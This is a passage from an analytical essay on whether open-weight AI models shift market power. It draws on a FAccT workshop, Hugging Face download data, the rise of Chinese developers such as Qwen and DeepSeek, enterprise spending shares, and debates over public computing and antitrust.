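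Firms lower in the table have more freedom but need more skill to use it. A software company with a hundred engineers can use the weights to avoid depending on a platform, but an accountancy firm with four employees may get more from a captive platform than from weights it cannot install. Openness can therefore widen the gap between firms with technical staff and firms without.

Some developers have also tried to control what people make with a model's outputs. According to Foster, Google's licence for Gemma in 2024 also covered any model trained on Gemma's outputs. If a firm used Gemma to write practice questions for its own model, Google's terms could have applied to that model too. He considers such licences fairly weak because they are hard to enforce.

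Dependent firms can still learn from the relationship. Foster cites research on older industries in which suppliers took over work that leading companies considered unprofitable, and some of that work became profitable when technology changed. Firms that adapt open models might benefit in the same way, especially if computing gets cheaper. This is a prediction, and Foster says that his working paper, which classifies relationships using published information about models and licences, needs case studies of the firms concerned.

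### A workshop on responsible openness

Smith and her co-authors studied what people outside the usual corporate debate want from openness, and presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. For their workshop, the organisers listed 88 people to invite and added 12 whom others had nominated. Seventy-five people registered: 41 from academia, 15 from civil society or non-profits, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation.

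The first day consisted of talks and panels. On the second, groups of seven to nine people imagined a desirable world ten years ahead, proposed actions that might lead to it, and listed questions for research. They wrote ideas on sticky notes and sorted them into themes. The organisers did not ask for a consensus, because they thought seeking one would discourage minority views. Afterwards, the researchers looked for recurring themes in the notes and for proposals that would be hard to carry out together.

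The participants largely agreed on the future they wanted, which included less concentrated power and more democratic control of AI. They disagreed more when they had to propose actions, and Smith and colleagues identified four tensions.

| Tension | One kind of proposal | A conflicting or competing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Is openness an end or a means? | Protect developers of open models from legal penalties | Hold developers liable for foreseeable harm |
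| Should people expand openness or make access more useful? | Release more models and datasets | Teach people to use them, and build small models for particular needs |
| Should openness be mandatory or conditional? | Make openness compulsory | Keep some systems closed to protect marginalised communities |
| Is openness enough by itself? | Treat models as a commons, so that shared governance can develop | Make sure first that a wide range of people can build and govern them |

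The conflict over liability shows why the first tension matters. Someone who values openness for its own sake may want to remove every legal risk that discourages a release, while someone who values it because it helps people will want a developer to be liable for a release that foreseeably hurts people.

Smith and colleagues conclude that these disagreements help companies, because a respectable argument exists for almost any degree of openness. A company that publishes everything can appeal to transparency, one that withholds the training data can cite privacy, and one that withholds the weights can cite safety. A company that releases only a small model can say that small models suit local needs better. None of these arguments has to be dishonest, so a company can choose the most profitable degree of openness and then find a good reason for it.

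Outsiders can check whether a company acts consistently with the reason it gives. If it withholds data to protect privacy, it should be willing to publish the parts that contain no personal information. If it restricts a licence for safety, the restrictions should apply to dangerous uses, not to customers with high revenue. A company that fails this test probably had another motive, though it has not necessarily lied.

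The workshop is better evidence of disagreement among participants than of company behavior, because the researchers did not study any company's decisions. Most participants were based in the United States, and Smith and colleagues warn that their results may reflect selection bias and are not statistically representative of the field. The researchers inferred the tensions mainly from contradictory proposals, because participants seldom disagreed openly. The researcher who led the analysis had helped to run the event. Widder co-authored the study, so it does not independently support his earlier criticism.

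### Who gained when the old leaders lost ground

If releasing models openly did not shift power, the companies that dominated open models in 2021 should still dominate them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), tested this with Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To reduce the effect of automated downloads, they counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons, they also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old programs keep downloading models that nobody uses anymore.

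Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of model downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The share for all companies combined fell from about 70 percent to 37 percent, while the share for individuals with no listed affiliation rose from 17 to 39 percent. Much of the change followed the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Thousands of people made small additions to it that reproduced particular artistic styles, at far less cost than training a new image generator.

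Longpre and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squares of market shares. Ten developers with 10 percent each give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, while a monopoly gives 1. Concentration among models, developers and countries fell sharply after 2022 but began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gained users. The two accounted for 14 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

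The figures cover only downloadable models, so OpenAI's decline in them does not mean that its hosted services lost customers. The early leaders mostly offered small models for sorting or comparing text, which are a different product from today's assistants. Download counts also do not measure how much people use a model.

Download figures are also easy to misreport. Hugging Face writes that the 200 most popular models receive 49.6 percent of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute that percentage to 2,875 models, which they obtained by taking the top 200 of each week over five years. These are still only about a third of one percent of the models they studied.

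The share of Chinese developers depends heavily on what one counts.

| What was counted | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of recent models, at most one per user per day | August 2024 – August 2025 | 17.1% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Downloads on Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| New fine-tuned models, by the model they started from | September 2025 | 63% | The Decoder |
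| American companies' spending on open models | 2026 | 89% | 观察者网 |

The low figure in the first row probably understates the use of Chinese models. If volunteers compress a DeepSeek model and publish the result, the first row appears to attribute it to the volunteers. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, reporting an analysis from Stanford, counts it under the original developer instead. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* puts China's share of downloads of popular new models at 44 percent. All these counts show China ahead of the United States. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that China took the lead in the summer of 2025 and that the gap then widened.

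Qwen benefited most. In December 2025 its five most popular recent models had more downloads than all the tracked models of OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. By August 2026, people had built 2.6 times as many models on Qwen as on all of Meta's models, according to Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes how more users can lead to more adapted versions, which then attract still more users.

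*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for an American commission that monitors China, gives a similar account of Chinese models in general. Luong argues that wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which leads to more adoption. If she is right, openness can create a dominant company as well as weaken one. But a lead based on free downloads can be short. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and Meta's Llama lost its lead although many developers had built on it.

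### Who does the adapting and who gets paid

Repackagers benefit from openness without training large models. They compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it fits on a laptop, or convert it for a particular program. Three such groups accounted for more than 22 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025. Repackagers influence which models ordinary people can run, but they need developers to release models worth repackaging.

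Larger companies can also buy intermediaries. Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had overtaken Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter thus provides evidence of both a new competitor's success and an established company's interest in controlling access to models.

New developers have also entered the market. Baidu published no models on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, and three South Korean models were trending on the site at once in February 2026. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) names Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab as recent American challengers to the Chinese developers. But Baidu was already a large company, and the South Korean government chose and supported several of the country's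 developers.

The clearest gains have gone to software companies that build on other companies' weights. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, introduced Composer 2, a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026), a Chinese report on an American survey, adds that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models in their services. Cursor can now offer its own model alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell programming assistants, and this strengthens its position when it negotiates with them. It still relies on another developer to publish the next base model, though it has several to choose from.

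Few companies have gone as far as Cursor. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 400 people who decide on AI spending at American companies. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports from the survey that the share of AI developers who train existing models further rose only from 6 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026, and that 91 percent of those developers relied on outside partners. Cursor itself used another company's servers for part of the training.

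The survey also shows who gets the money. American companies spent about $177 billion on AI in 2026, and 69 percent of it went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, up from 50 percent a year earlier. Open models grew quickly as well. Their share, apparently measured in tokens, rose from 11 to 19 percent. But customers paid an average of only $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open models would have received

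(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 percent

of what customers paid for tokens. Mozilla's estimate of open models' share of revenue is also 4 percent. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which gives it an interest in a story of closed models' success, but the agreement with Mozilla makes this particular result more credible.

Even the small amount spent on open models is concentrated. Kimi received 61 percent of it, DeepSeek 15, GLM 11, Llama 7 and Qwen 3. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.41, and the 2023 American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18. Qwen's low share also shows that downloads are a poor guide to income, because anyone who runs a small Qwen model on their own computer pays Alibaba nothing.

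Power has therefore moved mainly from some companies to others. Google and Meta lost influence over open models, Chinese developers gained it, and companies with good engineers became less dependent on any single supplier. Ordinary users benefit from lower prices and more alternatives, but most do not control a model in Stallman's sense. Meanwhile, three companies that keep their best models closed increased their share of spending.

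These results support the modest version of Widder, Whittaker and West's criticism, since spending became more concentrated despite several years of open releases. They do not support the claim that openness increased the concentration. Closed models improved quickly, and without open competitors the three leading companies might have taken an even larger share. The rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot also counts against a strong version of the third step, because both companies became important without owning a large cloud business.

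Users also appear to be losing the ability to inspect what they download. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79 percent of downloads up to 2022 but only about 39 percent in 2025. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users with powerful computers thus run very large models, while most people still download small ones.

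### Public computing, antitrust and their costs

Many of the critics want governments to provide computing power because, in their argument, it is the scarcest resource. Participants in Smith and colleagues' workshop proposed public or shared computing centres and "public option" AI systems, which would be available to everyone alongside commercial ones. Hugging Face reports that Europe and Britain are debating public funding for data centres that could train and run open models. Switzerland has already used a public supercomputer to train Apertus.

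The first objection is cost. Leading companies spend billions on a model and then start on the next, and a government that tried to keep up would have less money for other public services. It would also buy most of its processors from Nvidia, so it would strengthen one powerful company while competing with others. Some people fear the government's own power more, because a ministry that decides who may use a public computer could favour friendly researchers or refuse a project that embarrasses it.

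These objections are strongest against a single national rival to the best commercial models. They matter less if a public centre gives many universities and small firms computing time, under published rules, to train small models that companies neglect. Several groups at the workshop preferred small models for particular purposes, and Smith and colleagues warn against seeking one publicly governed model as a universal alternative. But small public models would do little to reduce the power of companies whose customers want the most capable assistant.

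Widder, Whittaker and West also argue that openness needs to go together with antitrust enforcement and stronger privacy law. An antitrust authority could stop a cloud company from favouring its own models, or block a chipmaker from buying a competitor. The Android case shows that such action can change a company's behaviour, but slowly. The European Commission opened its investigation in April 2015 and decided more than three years later. Google then allowed manufacturers in Europe to sell other versions of Android alongside phones with its apps, but phones without Google's apps remained rare there. Customers and app developers had already settled on Google's services.

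Antitrust action might also reduce the supply of free models. Meta funds its models with advertising revenue and Alibaba with revenue from online shopping and cloud computing, while Nvidia supports Ai2 because open models help it sell chips. If an authority broke up these companies, they would have less money and less reason to give models away. An authority in one country also has limited power over developers in another, which matters now that American companies spend most of their open-model budgets on Chinese models.

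Narrower rules avoid some of these problems. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor. It addresses the difficulty of leaving a host like Amazon and doesn't require breaking up any company, but it doesn't make processors cheaper. Workshop participants suggested that governments could also buy only AI systems that come with proper documentation and use open data standards. A large public buyer can change what suppliers offer without forcing openness on the whole market. But public agencies might have to do without the best system whenever its developer refuses the conditions. A tax office could probably accept a weaker system for sorting letters, but a public hospital might not accept one for diagnosing cancer.
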